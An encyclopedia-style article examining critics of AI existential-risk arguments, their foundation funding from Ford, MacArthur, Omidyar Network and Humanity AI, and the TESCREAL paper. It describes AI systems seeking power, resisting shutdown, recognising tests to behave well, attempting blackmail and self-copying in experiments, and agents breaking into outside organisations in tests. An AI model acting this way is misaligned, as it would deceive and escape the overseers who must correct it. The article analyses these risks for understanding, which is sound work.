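# Foundation-Funded Critics of Existential-Risk Arguments about AI

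## The existential-risk argument and the ways to dispute it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and other founders of computing raised the worry decades ago. It reached a wide public in 2023, when researchers, company heads and politicians signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a one-sentence call to make reducing this risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

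Two research fields study what can go wrong with AI. AI ethics mainly concerns the present-day harms of deployed systems, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and wrongful decisions. In a typical project, researchers might test whether a bank's credit software rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, and ask who is responsible. AI safety mainly concerns advanced systems that pursue goals nobody intended, that people misuse, or that people can no longer control. The difference is one of emphasis, and a researcher who studies why a chatbot misleads its users could belong to either field.

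The Ford and MacArthur foundations and Omidyar Network, all American philanthropies, have paid for research on present-day harms from AI. Some of the people and organisations they funded have also published well-known criticism of existential-risk arguments. Whether these critics have answered the argument depends on which part of it, if any, they disputed.

### The argument in five premises

1. People will build AI systems that are more capable than humans at most consequential tasks. Picture a system that writes better software than a firm's best engineers, runs better experiments than its scientists, and keeps a year-long project on course without supervision.

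2. Developers cannot reliably give such systems the goals they intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

3. Systems with the wrong goals would tend to gain resources and resist correction. Suppose a system's goal is to maximise the return of an investment fund. It earns nothing once someone switches it off and earns more with a larger budget, so plans that keep it running and enlarge its budget beat plans that do not. This requires no malice and no survival instinct.

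4. People would fail to notice or correct this in time. A company sees good behaviour in testing, because the system can tell a test from real use. Two years later the system handles the company's payments, code and security. Someone finds the problem then, but switching the system off would stop the business, and competitors are running the same software.

5. The result could be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People might survive and still have no say in how anyone runs the power grid, the farms or the armies, much as chimpanzees survive today on terms that humans set.

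*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) laid out a stricter version with six premises and a deadline of 2070. Carlsmith split the first step in two, because capable systems could become affordable without anyone having a strong reason to build them. His systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, but not necessarily at most tasks. They also make plans that take account of what power would bring.

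In his version of the second step, he claimed that a well-behaved system would be much harder to build than one that misbehaves and still looks attractive enough to deploy. Showing that safe systems are possible does not refute this, because he did not claim they were impossible. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reduces the later steps to misalignment (systems develop goals that conflict with human ones), power-seeking and disempowerment.

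The second premise describes something that does happen in small systems and experiments. In the coin experiment, which comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the training signal was fine but the agent learned the wrong lesson from it. More than 100 independent experts wrote the report, using evidence published before December 2025. In other cases, the goal itself is a poor stand-in for what people want. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. Any claim that such failures would continue once developers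 have more practice and much more to lose is a forecast.

The third premise is supported more by reasoning than by observation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the idea that a system can reach almost any final goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal and has more resources. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The laboratory evidence is newer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists behaviours seen in controlled experiments as possible early warnings, including attempted self-preservation, blackmail, and attempts by a model to copy itself out of its developer's control.

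Such experiments deserve some suspicion. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that loss of control would require. They rated six of the eight "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence rather than estimating probability. Many of the experiments gave the model an explicit goal or put it in a contrived crisis, so the model may just have been playing the part the scenario offered. The experiments also covered systems only up to mid-2025, a generation behind the frontier by the time of writing.

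Uuk and colleagues' rating of "situational awareness" bears directly on the fourth premise. They judged this capability, which includes a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, to be weakly implausible, because a model that recognises a test may only be remembering published test questions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models regularly identify tests as tests. The dispute matters less to the fourth premise than it seems to, because a test misleads the tester just as badly when the model recognises it from memory. The premise is easier to dispute over deployment. Loss of control would require capable systems, a tendency to use their capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives them access and permissions, and people choose the setting. Commercial rivalry may push people to choose carelessly, but that claim is as much about firms and governments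 as about machines.

The chimpanzee comparison under the fifth premise is weaker than its popularity suggests. Carlsmith himself called it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but never ruled them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will steer much of how AI systems are developed.

### The misuse route

In a second route to catastrophe, the AI does what it is told, and someone uses it to kill large numbers of people, most plausibly with a biological or chemical weapon. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers repurposed an AI system designed to find medicines and generated thousands of candidate chemical agents, some of them potentially deadlier than known weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts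 at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The report also describes the evidence on whether AI helps weapon-makers in practice as mixed, because an attacker still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

This route does not depend on the second and third premises, because the system does what its user asks. It also requires much less than the first premise, because skill in one dangerous field is enough. Proof that AI systems will never have goals of their own would not refute it. Its weak point is the step from catastrophe to extinction, because showing that a weapon could kill millions does not show that it could kill everyone.

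### Kinds of reply

The most direct reply is to deny a technical premise, meaning a claim about what AI systems can do, how they come to have goals, or whether people could correct them. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, does this. As reconstructed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), he expects personal AI assistants to screen out manipulative AI the way spam filters screen out junk mail, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. If he is right, the fourth premise is false and the argument fails.

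Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two camps disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and seldom about present facts. Guests on one technology podcast are an unusual sample, though, and other kinds of objection probably matter more elsewhere.

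The priority objection is that attention or money should go to present-day harms first, whether or not the risk is real. Suppose a city council has £300,000 left in its budget. One official wants to spend it on auditing the software that assesses housing benefit, which wrongly cut off 900 families last year. Another wants to give it to a fund for research on controlling advanced AI. A councillor argues for the audit because the families need help now, the council is responsible for the software, and the council's money would make almost no difference to how the largest companies build AI. She is right, and would be even if all five premises were true, because her reasons don't concern the goals of future systems or anyone's ability to correct them.

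Her objection settles the council's decision because the two projects compete for the same money and the council can fix only one of the problems. It loses force if either condition changes. A national parliament can pass laws on both benefit software and advanced AI in the same year, and it has some power over the companies. If its members do have to choose, they need to know how large the risk is, so they have to assess the premises of the existential-risk argument. A related factual claim, the distraction claim, is that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or law-making away from present-day harms. That claim needs its own evidence, because a council could rightly put the audit first even if nobody was distracted.

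The political objection is that talk of existential risk serves the interests of companies, states or a narrow social group. A firm that warns of its product's terrible power also advertises that power, and may get to help officials write the rules. How much this matters depends on why someone believes in the risk. The signatories' interests are relevant to a reader persuaded by the signatures under the 2023 statement, because that reader is relying on their judgement, but their motives matter very little to someone who has worked through the argument's premises.

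A related objection is that people should distrust the argument because of the movements or ideologies it came from. Bad origins don't make a claim false, but they can explain how people came to accept it without scrutiny. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a system meant to match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks, but the term has no settled definition. A critic may reasonably ask whether people accept the first premise on evidence or because their circle has always talked that way, but the critic then has to examine the evidence.

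The last objection is that nobody can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy. Critics can find plenty of support for this in the published estimates. Carlsmith put the chance at about 5 per cent by 2070, raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later, and called his estimate "highly-unstable" and subjective. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had put his own numbers into Carlsmith's premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3 per cent, later raised to 4. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, gave 10 to 20 per cent for extinction within thirty years. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave 15 per cent in September 2026 for a catastrophic loss of control within three years. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde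 contre un risque* (2026) gives those last two figures side by side, although they concern different outcomes over different periods. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano spoke the same month of "meaningful risk", which could describe almost any of these estimates.

Part of the spread in estimates comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five premises, which compounds moderate disagreements about each one. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends at 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Someone who gives each 60 per cent ends at about 8 per cent, roughly a quarter as much.

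Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of AI companies, combined this objection with the priority objection. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, she said that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous assessment. She has a point against any policy whose justification depends on a figure, such as one based on a cost-benefit comparison with flood defences. But if nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, there is no basis for calling it negligible, and a precaution that costs little enough to be worth taking at a 1 per cent chance does not require a more precise estimate.

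### Who paid for the argument

Who paid for these arguments matters even if every author is honest. A funder doesn't need to tell anyone what to write, because it chooses people whose views it already finds promising. Those people get time to write while people with other views do something else, so readers see a selected sample. This happens on both sides. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. Three of the six people behind the Uuk study work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023. Risto Uuk also co-wrote the paper with Swoboda, which finds the popular objections inadequate.

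Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics had made their case mostly in interviews and opinion pieces, with hardly any rigorous scholarly versions. The case may be weak, or nobody may have paid people to write it up properly, and counting papers cannot show which. Shared funding is a reason to give less weight to the number of critics and to their authority, because ten essays by ten grantees of one foundation are weaker evidence than ten independent judgements. The steps of an argument need no discount where a reader can check them, and a finding that goes against its authors' likely sympathies deserves extra weight. For example, Uuk and colleagues, half of whom work for an organisation that campaigns on the risk, went no further than "weakly plausible", even though they admit that their 19 studies probably over-represent striking positive results.

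## The foundations and what their grants paid for

The Ford Foundation has an endowment of $16 billion and works mainly on poverty, injustice and democracy. The MacArthur Foundation backs a few large causes at a time, including climate change, criminal justice reform and local news in the United States. Omidyar Network, which the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam set up in 2004, invests in companies as well as giving to charities. All three had older causes in mind when they came to AI, and those causes influenced what they chose to fund.

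The foundations make two main kinds of grant. A project grant pays for a stated piece of work, such as one researcher's post. General support pays for whatever the organisation does, so it could fund an essay about human extinction without the grant record showing it. Young organisations often lack charitable status, so an established charity receives the money for them as their "fiscal sponsor". Ford's database, for example, lists its early grants to the DAIR Institute under the name Code for Science and Society.

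### The 2017 fund

In January 2017 five donors created the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund with $27 million. Omidyar Network and Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, each committed $10 million, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). The Knight Foundation, which funds journalism and the arts, committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta added $1 million each. Ford and MacArthur were not among the donors.

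Hoffman, Omidyar Network and Knight shared the fund's board with two university centres, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Omidyar Network (2017) announced the first $7.6 million that July, and $5.9 million of it went to those two centres. The arrangement was open, since the donors had chosen the centres as the fund's base from the start. Still, a board that includes the largest recipients is badly placed to judge whether others would have used the money better.

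Seven other organisations shared the remaining $1.7 million. AI Now, then a young research group in New York, was to study bias, data collection and healthcare in systems already in use. Data & Society, also in New York, was to study the human labour hidden in supposedly automatic systems. Access Now, a digital rights group, was to help put the European Union's new data protection law into practice. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge received money for interpretability, working out how a system reaches its outputs. The reason for this work was the same European law, but AI safety researchers also work on interpretability, hoping to catch unintended goals.

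The fund's three starting topics were the quality of news and information, criminal and social justice, and self-driving cars. Nobody quoted in either announcement raised the loss of control over advanced systems, though Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, came close to doing so. He saw a common thread in "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people", which worried him whenever it separated large decisions from human understanding and accountability. Zittrain seems to have had ordinary delegation in mind, one decision at a time. But a society that delegated enough decisions could lose control of its future even if no system had the wrong goals.

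### Grants to DAIR and AI Now

Timnit Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after she announced that Google had fired her as co-lead of its AI ethics team. She and Google had argued over her paper on the dangers of large language models, and Google disputes her account. Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* reported that the institute started with $3.7 million. The Washington Post, quoted in Civic Tech Field Guide's *DAIR Institute*, listed the funders as the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center.

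DAIR's announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), leaves out Rockefeller. The Rockefeller Foundation announced its grant of nearly $200,000 the following March, in *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022). This grant and the press figure probably overlap, so adding them risks counting Rockefeller twice. Ford and MacArthur gave $1 million each, which leaves about $1.5 million for Kapor and Open Society if the press figure included Rockefeller.

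The grants' stated purposes were short and similar. The Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* (DAIR) gives the aim as research "by and for the benefit of marginalized communities". Rockefeller wanted DAIR to document the harms that AI does to such groups and to make research on them easier to read. The Rockefeller Foundation's own grant record has a more positive emphasis, describing a research centre that would use AI to benefit these groups.

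Much of DAIR's work fits these descriptions. One early project was a public data set on how apartheid still affects land use in South Africa. An AI analysis of aerial images suggested that between 2011 and 2017, in a region where many poor people live close together, most of the vacant land became housing for the wealthy. The MacArthur Foundation's *Building a More Equitable AI Design for Underrepresented Languages* describes DAIR's efforts to involve speakers of neglected languages in designing and running AI systems. DAIR's grant reports give little sign that it also takes part in the debate about human extinction.

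Ford Foundation renewed its core support in August 2023 with the same wording. Its next grant, *General Support*, of April 2025, has no stated purpose. In the same year MacArthur gave general operating support, and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* describes three lines of work: data that marginalised groups can use to campaign for change, research methods that do not exploit the people studied, and "Alternative Tech Futures". The last heading is broad enough to cover criticism of other people's visions of the future, including those that predict human extinction.

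Foundations funded AI Now almost from its beginnings. MacArthur Foundation's *Grantee Profile* for New York University lists $10,000 for the AI Now Symposium at the MIT Media Lab on 10 July 2017, the day the Ethics and Governance fund announced its own grant to AI Now. That October, a Ford Foundation grant, *For the AI Now Institute to establish a Civil Rights Program Associate*, paid for a post to guide research on AI and civil rights. Two years later, Ford's *Core support for AI Now Institute’s Policy Research Program* funded work on rights and liberties. Ford's 2022 grant, *Core support for the AI Now Institute/Cadence Project Committee’s research*, funded work on the ethical use and regulation of AI.

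By November 2025 the subject had become the companies. Ford Foundation's *General support for AI Now's research* paid for work on the harms of "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry", and its *General support for research on diagnosing the harms of unaccountable* added a smaller sum for the same purpose that month. The grantee is at least as likely as the foundation to have led this shift from civil rights to corporate power, because the wording of a grant often comes from the applicant's proposal, and the records do not show who wrote these descriptions.

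In February 2026 AI Now received its largest listed grant, $2 million to expand its work on national security and AI, which the MacArthur Foundation announced in *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*. Three months later Humanity AI, a new coalition, gave $500,000 each to AI Now and DAIR from its pooled fund (Ford Foundation, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*).

| Date | Funder | To DAIR | To AI Now |
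|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | MacArthur Foundation | | $10,000 |
| October 2017 | Ford Foundation | | $250,000 |
| August 2019 | Ford Foundation | | $250,000 |
| October 2021 | Ford Foundation | $1,000,000 | |
| 2021 | MacArthur Foundation | $1,000,000 | |
| March 2022 | Rockefeller Foundation | nearly $200,000 | |
| April 2022 | Ford Foundation | | $170,000 |
| August 2023 | Ford Foundation | $1,100,000 | |
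| April 2025 | Ford Foundation | $1,250,000 | |
| 2025 | MacArthur Foundation | $800,000 | |
| November 2025 | Ford Foundation | | $1,015,000 |
| November 2025 | Ford Foundation | | $367,500 |
| February 2026 | MacArthur Foundation | | $2,000,000 |
| May 2026 | Humanity AI, per Ford Foundation | $500,000 | $500,000 |

These grants add up to about $5.85 million for DAIR and $4.56 million for AI Now. Both totals are too low because DAIR's leaves out Kapor and Open Society, which did not publish their shares with the launch, and AI Now's leaves out its part of the $1.7 million from 2017. Even so, they suggest that each organisation has received roughly one or two million dollars a year from these funders in recent years, enough for a small staff.

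### The $200 million of November 2023

In November 2023, the week of Britain's AI safety summit, ten foundations announced a joint initiative aligned with the AI priorities of the American vice-president, Kamala Harris. They included Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar Network, Kapor and Open Society.

The $200 million in the announcement appears to be existing funding rather than a new pledge. MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes the members as "already investing" more than that sum, and Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* describes them as having "invested" it. Only the wording in Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest*, where the members "are collectively contributing" the money, could easily include new grants. For the future, the foundations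 promised to coordinate. They did not break the total down by member or recipient, so it does not show how much went to critics of existential-risk arguments.

Ford's announcement named specific harms that worried the members, including discrimination against marginalised communities, threats to elections, the treatment of workers and monopoly in the technology industry. It also mentioned threats to "national and international security" and included a promise to address "existing harms and emerging challenges together". That wording could cover research on AI-assisted biological weapons, but nothing of that kind appears among the examples of work the members already supported.

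### Humanity AI

In October 2025, six of those ten foundations and four new partners launched Humanity AI, a commitment of $500 million over five years. MacArthur and Omidyar Network co-chair it. According to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025), the members choose among five themes: democracy, education, the humanities, labour and the economy, and security.

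The headline figure averages $10 million a year for each foundation. Members will give most of it through their own "aligned" grants, which have to fit at least one of the five themes. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, which manages money for other donors, runs a separate pooled fund for joint grants. By October 2026 the pooled fund had awarded $8 million, or 1.6 per cent of the total.

MacArthur's $10 million of aligned grants from February 2026 are a fair sample of the other stream. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics (LSE) received $2 million each. The grant to Brookings, a Washington think tank, is meant to help decision-makers write policies that keep AI's benefits and reduce its risks, and LSE's is meant to fund a global forum on AI and social science. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million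 each. Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group shared the remaining $1 million.

The first pooled grants were announced on 12 May 2026 in Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The $18 million includes $10 million that Humanity AI had set aside for an open call and not yet awarded. The remaining $8 million was for 12 organisations. Ten received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by Data & Society that will bring people together in public libraries to discuss who should direct AI. The twelfth organisation is presumably the Digital Public Library of America, Data & Society's partner in the project.

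AI Now and DAIR together received one eighth of the $8 million. AI Now's share is for policy research on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and DAIR's is for connecting researchers in the communities that AI affects. Several of the other recipients are not radical critics, and someone building a campaign against existential-risk arguments would have chosen a very different list. The Council on Foreign Relations, an establishment foreign-policy think tank, is to produce analysis of AI issues facing the United States and the world. Partnership on AI brings technology companies together with academics, charities and the media. The Pulitzer Center trains journalists to report on AI, Student Defense is writing guidance for poorer colleges, and Kinfolk Tech works on art and collective memory.

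The open call has produced no grants yet. Humanity AI had promised it for the summer and announced it on 10 September, with applications due by 21 October (Humanity AI 2026). Grants will range from $75,000 to $1 million, so $10 million could pay for between 10 and 133 projects. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) requires that the people AI affects lead the work and excludes projects that are mainly research. A teachers' union drawing up rules for AI in schools could therefore apply, but a philosopher seeking funding to rebut or defend Carlsmith could not.

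Other donors give similar or larger sums. *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2025) reported that the Gates Foundation, the Ballmer Group and others had just promised $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools to help public defenders, parole officers and social workers. On the other side of the existential-risk argument, Open Philanthropy had put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety by 2023.

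### What the descriptions leave out

None of the descriptions of these grants mentions existential risk, whether to study it or to refute it. The word "existential" appears once, in the note about MacArthur at the end of Omidyar Network's launch announcement, where it refers to climate change. So at least one of these foundations accepts the idea of a threat to everyone's future but has not applied it to AI.

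At the launch, MacArthur Foundation explained the "security" theme, which might have included existential risk, with the examples of driverless cars and automated decisions about credit and lending. Omidyar Network's description is broader, covering security risks in sectors such as climate and energy, but is still far from the risk of systems that resist correction. AI Now's $2 million for national security work could most easily cover catastrophic risk, because military AI can kill people on a large scale, but MacArthur's one-line description does not discuss that risk.

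Partnership on AI comes closest. According to Granted AI, a grant-listing site, MacArthur gave it $750,000 in 2025 for a little over three years. The listing includes "Safety Critical AI" among the organisation's programmes, next to fairness and media integrity. The grant was for general support, so some of it may well pay for safety work, though MacArthur did not single that work out.

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests, but these incidents seem to have changed little. Humanity AI's September announcement, written afterwards, describes AI's growing impact on "people's lives, jobs, and communities" and does not mention the break-ins. The open call covers only three of Humanity AI's five themes (education, labour and the economy, and the humanities) and leaves out security. Humanity AI may still pay for security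 work by other routes, but the call was its first large decision after the break-ins, and it did not include loss of control.

One rule in the call touches on the dispute. Where a project depends on AI models, Humanity AI will give priority to open-weight or open-source ones, which anyone can download and alter. This suits a school or a union, because no company can change the terms or withdraw the product. But open weights are more troubling to people worried about the misuse of AI to make weapons, because a developer who discovers a dangerous ability cannot recall the copies. The rule will add little to that danger, since the projects would mostly use existing models. It suggests that the drafters were thinking more about companies having too much control over AI than about nobody having enough.

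The foundations acted on the priority objection by funding work on present-day harms, so they never had to argue that those harms come first. A city council with £300,000 left can fairly leave advanced AI to somebody else. Ten foundations with $500 million are in a weaker position to do so, since they could afford to fund work on both. Their best defence is that Open Philanthropy and others already fund AI safety, so an extra dollar does more good elsewhere. This is a good defence, but like any priority objection, it doesn't address whether the premises of the existential-risk arguments are true.

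### Whether the money shaped the views

If the foundations had bought criticism of existential-risk arguments, one would expect authors to have adopted that criticism after their first grant, and few people without such grants to make it.

Gebru's case mostly doesn't fit, because her views on AI's present-day harms came before the funding. Her research on racial bias in facial recognition and her paper on large language models both predate DAIR. The funders chose her because of that record, and said so. At the launch, Allison Scott, who ran the Kapor Center, credited scholars like Gebru with showing that algorithms can be full of bias, and MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, praised her work on the harms of AI.

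The test is less conclusive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the $3.7 million was probably not the four founding funders' first money to Gebru. DAIR's announcement says they had "long supported" people in the field, "including Gebru", but gives no dates or amounts for the earlier support. Second, she published her criticism of existential-risk arguments, the view that matters here, mainly from 2023 onwards, after several grants. That is also when a mass audience first heard those arguments, so the late date is to be expected whether or not the money had any influence.

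Her later position was already partly visible in 2021, when she complained that AI "has been elevated to a superhuman level" that makes people believe it is inevitable and beyond their control. Ford had approved its grant two months earlier. She is unlikely to have formed this view in those two months, and it was more likely part of what the foundations liked about her.

The test hardly works for AI Now, because it had not existed for long before the funding began. The dates show only that the organisers had their subject before these funders paid for it. Omidyar Network already listed the AI Now symposium among existing efforts in its January 2017 announcement, half a year before any of the grants in the table. The organisers' later dispute with AI companies over safety came after years of support, so the dates cannot show what they would have thought without it.

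Some people reject the existential-risk argument without foundation money. Yann LeCun argued against it for years as chief AI scientist at Meta, which has an obvious interest in the public being relaxed about AI. His example is a limited guide to the foundation-funded critics, though, because he disputes the technical premises, while the foundations pay for an emphasis on power and present-day harms. A fair comparison would need critics who share that emphasis but have never had a grant from these funders and don't work beside people who have. Such critics surely exist, but in a field this small they may be hard to separate from the rest.

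On this evidence, the foundations mostly funded people who were already critics and changed their views little, if at all. Even so, the foundations decide which critics have a salary, and a journalist looking for a critic will find the salaried ones first.

If the funders' preferences affect what their grantees write, they most likely affect which objection the grantees choose. The Chronicle of Philanthropy described Humanity AI's aim as reducing developers' control over AI. *Who Controls AI?*, from Siegel Family Endowment, another founding member, goes further, saying that people who profit from AI have told its story for too long and that Humanity AI exists to challenge that story. MacArthur wants the public to understand that Silicon Valley's vision "is not inevitable", and DAIR describes itself in nearly the same words. A grantee who writes that warnings of extinction serve the companies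 is making an argument that fits the funders' stated views. A grantee who spends a year studying whether training produces systems with unintended goals may do better work but find it harder to get the grant renewed.

"Not inevitable" could also mean two different things. It could mean that people are able to stop or redirect AI. Plenty of those who fear extinction agree with that, which is why some of them have campaigned for a pause. Or it could mean that people will do so in time, a forecast that would defeat the existential-risk argument if it were true. The foundations have good grounds for the first claim but have not tried to show the second.

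Gebru also worried about funders' influence, but she was afraid of having to go easy on technology companies. In a Guardian op-ed that Tech Brew quoted, she argued that the technology leaders who pushed out people like her also control "big philanthropy" and the government's research agenda. She wrote that antagonising a potential funder would put her colleagues' jobs at risk as well as her own. DAIR hoped to protect itself by earning part of its income from consulting on AI ethics, and Gebru called for government money for independent research. Four years later, Ford and MacArthur were still paying for DAIR's general running costs.

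In 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, made the broader charge that industry money had shaped the whole idea of "ethical AI", and that the idea suited companies that preferred voluntary principles to binding law. The 2017 fund gives his argument some support. Hoffman, who sat on Microsoft's board, had provided 37 per cent of the money, and the Media Lab helped to distribute it. But the fund also paid Access Now to help enforce a binding European law against companies like Microsoft, so the charge fits some recipients much better than others.

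It may fit newer money better. On 1 October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced in *Supporting Communities* (2026) that it would give $50 million to 163 non-profits, five times the sum in Humanity AI's open call. The recipients provide community services, run arts organisations or do local journalism. They may spend the money as they like, on any company's AI tools or on none. Even with that freedom, a local newspaper that depends on the grant will still have to think about the next one when it writes about OpenAI.

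## The DAIR Institute: the TESCREAL paper and the reply to the pause letter

One of DAIR's two early lines of research dealt with people who worry about human extinction, though the descriptions of its grants never mention the subject. TIME reported that Gebru and her colleagues studied the technology industry's dependence on badly paid workers, many in poorer countries. Gebru also studied the ideologies of some of the people trying to build AGI.

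That second line led to *The TESCREAL Bundle: Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), which Gebru wrote with the philosopher Émile P. Torres. Torres was once a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to the far future, but had come to see longtermism as harmful. The pair coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series on eugenics for Truthdig, according to the host of a 2023 discussion whose transcript the site published as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

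The TESCREAL paper appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. The editors' *Introduction for the special issue* (Burrell and Metcalf, 2024) argued that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, one organiser said that the issue collected papers that had not found a publisher, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. If the editors are right about the mainstream, this may have been the only realistic way to publish. But reviewers who share a paper's outlook tend to correct its details without questioning its main inference.

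### From Galton to DeepMind

TESCREAL stands for seven ideologies or movements:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to become smarter, healthier and longer-lived, until their descendants are no longer quite human.
- Extropianism, a libertarian branch of transhumanism, adds faith in free markets and unlimited growth.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that AI will soon start improving itself, and that change will then become too fast for people to follow.
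- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to conscious machines and uploaded minds spreading through the universe.
- Rationalism here means the community around the blog LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better, and which came to see AI as one of the world's most important problems.
- Effective altruism is the project of doing as much good as possible with limited resources, using evidence and calculation.
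- Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres used writings by leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on the projects and the money moving between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

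The TESCREAL paper's history starts with Francis Galton, who argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities and who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer, or none. California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a template. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley wrote, under the heading of transhumanism, that humanity could transcend itself by controlling heredity. He became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later.

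Genetic engineering then made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation, without controlling who had children with whom. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave of eugenics. In 1988 the Extropy Institute brought together the first organised transhumanists. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an online companion to the paper, names Bostrom and Yudkowsky among the figures in that movement, and both later did much to spread fear of advanced AI. Yudkowsky started the Singularity Institute in 2000 with more than $1.6 million from the investor Peter Thiel.

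In 2007 the cosmist Ben Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, and he wanted AGI to be "transhuman". Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, co-founded DeepMind three years later with early funding from Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Thiel and Musk were also among those who pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in 2015. Most of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first year came from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz.

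The end of this chain is the best supported, because it rests on named people and sums of money. The beginning is also well supported, since Huxley was a transhumanist and a eugenicist at the same time. The middle is much weaker, because the main link between Huxley and the Extropians is a shared hope of surpassing human nature. The Extropians wanted individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas the earlier movement had sterilised people against their will.

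Gebru and Torres reply that the old prejudices survived the change. They cite 1996 messages from the Extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and they quote Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, on an internal scoring system that deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100. This evidence is damaging because it shows that such attitudes existed close to the top of two of the movements, but Gebru and Torres would need something like a survey to support calling them "pervasive".

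Effective altruism fits poorly in the TESCREAL family tree. It began with global poverty, and a nurse who gives a tenth of her salary for malaria nets did not get the idea from Huxley. It belongs in the bundle because some of its leaders and donors also belong to the other groups, but those social ties are little evidence of shared descent.

The goal of building a general machine intelligence is also older than organised transhumanism. The 1955 proposal that launched the field of AI aimed at machines capable of the most advanced human thinking, and the Extropy Institute was founded 33 years later. Gebru and Torres know this history. Researchers grew wary of grand promises when funding collapsed, and Goertzel's circle later made them again. The evidence therefore supports the claim that transhumanists revived the goal, which is much weaker than the claim that the goal descends from Galton.

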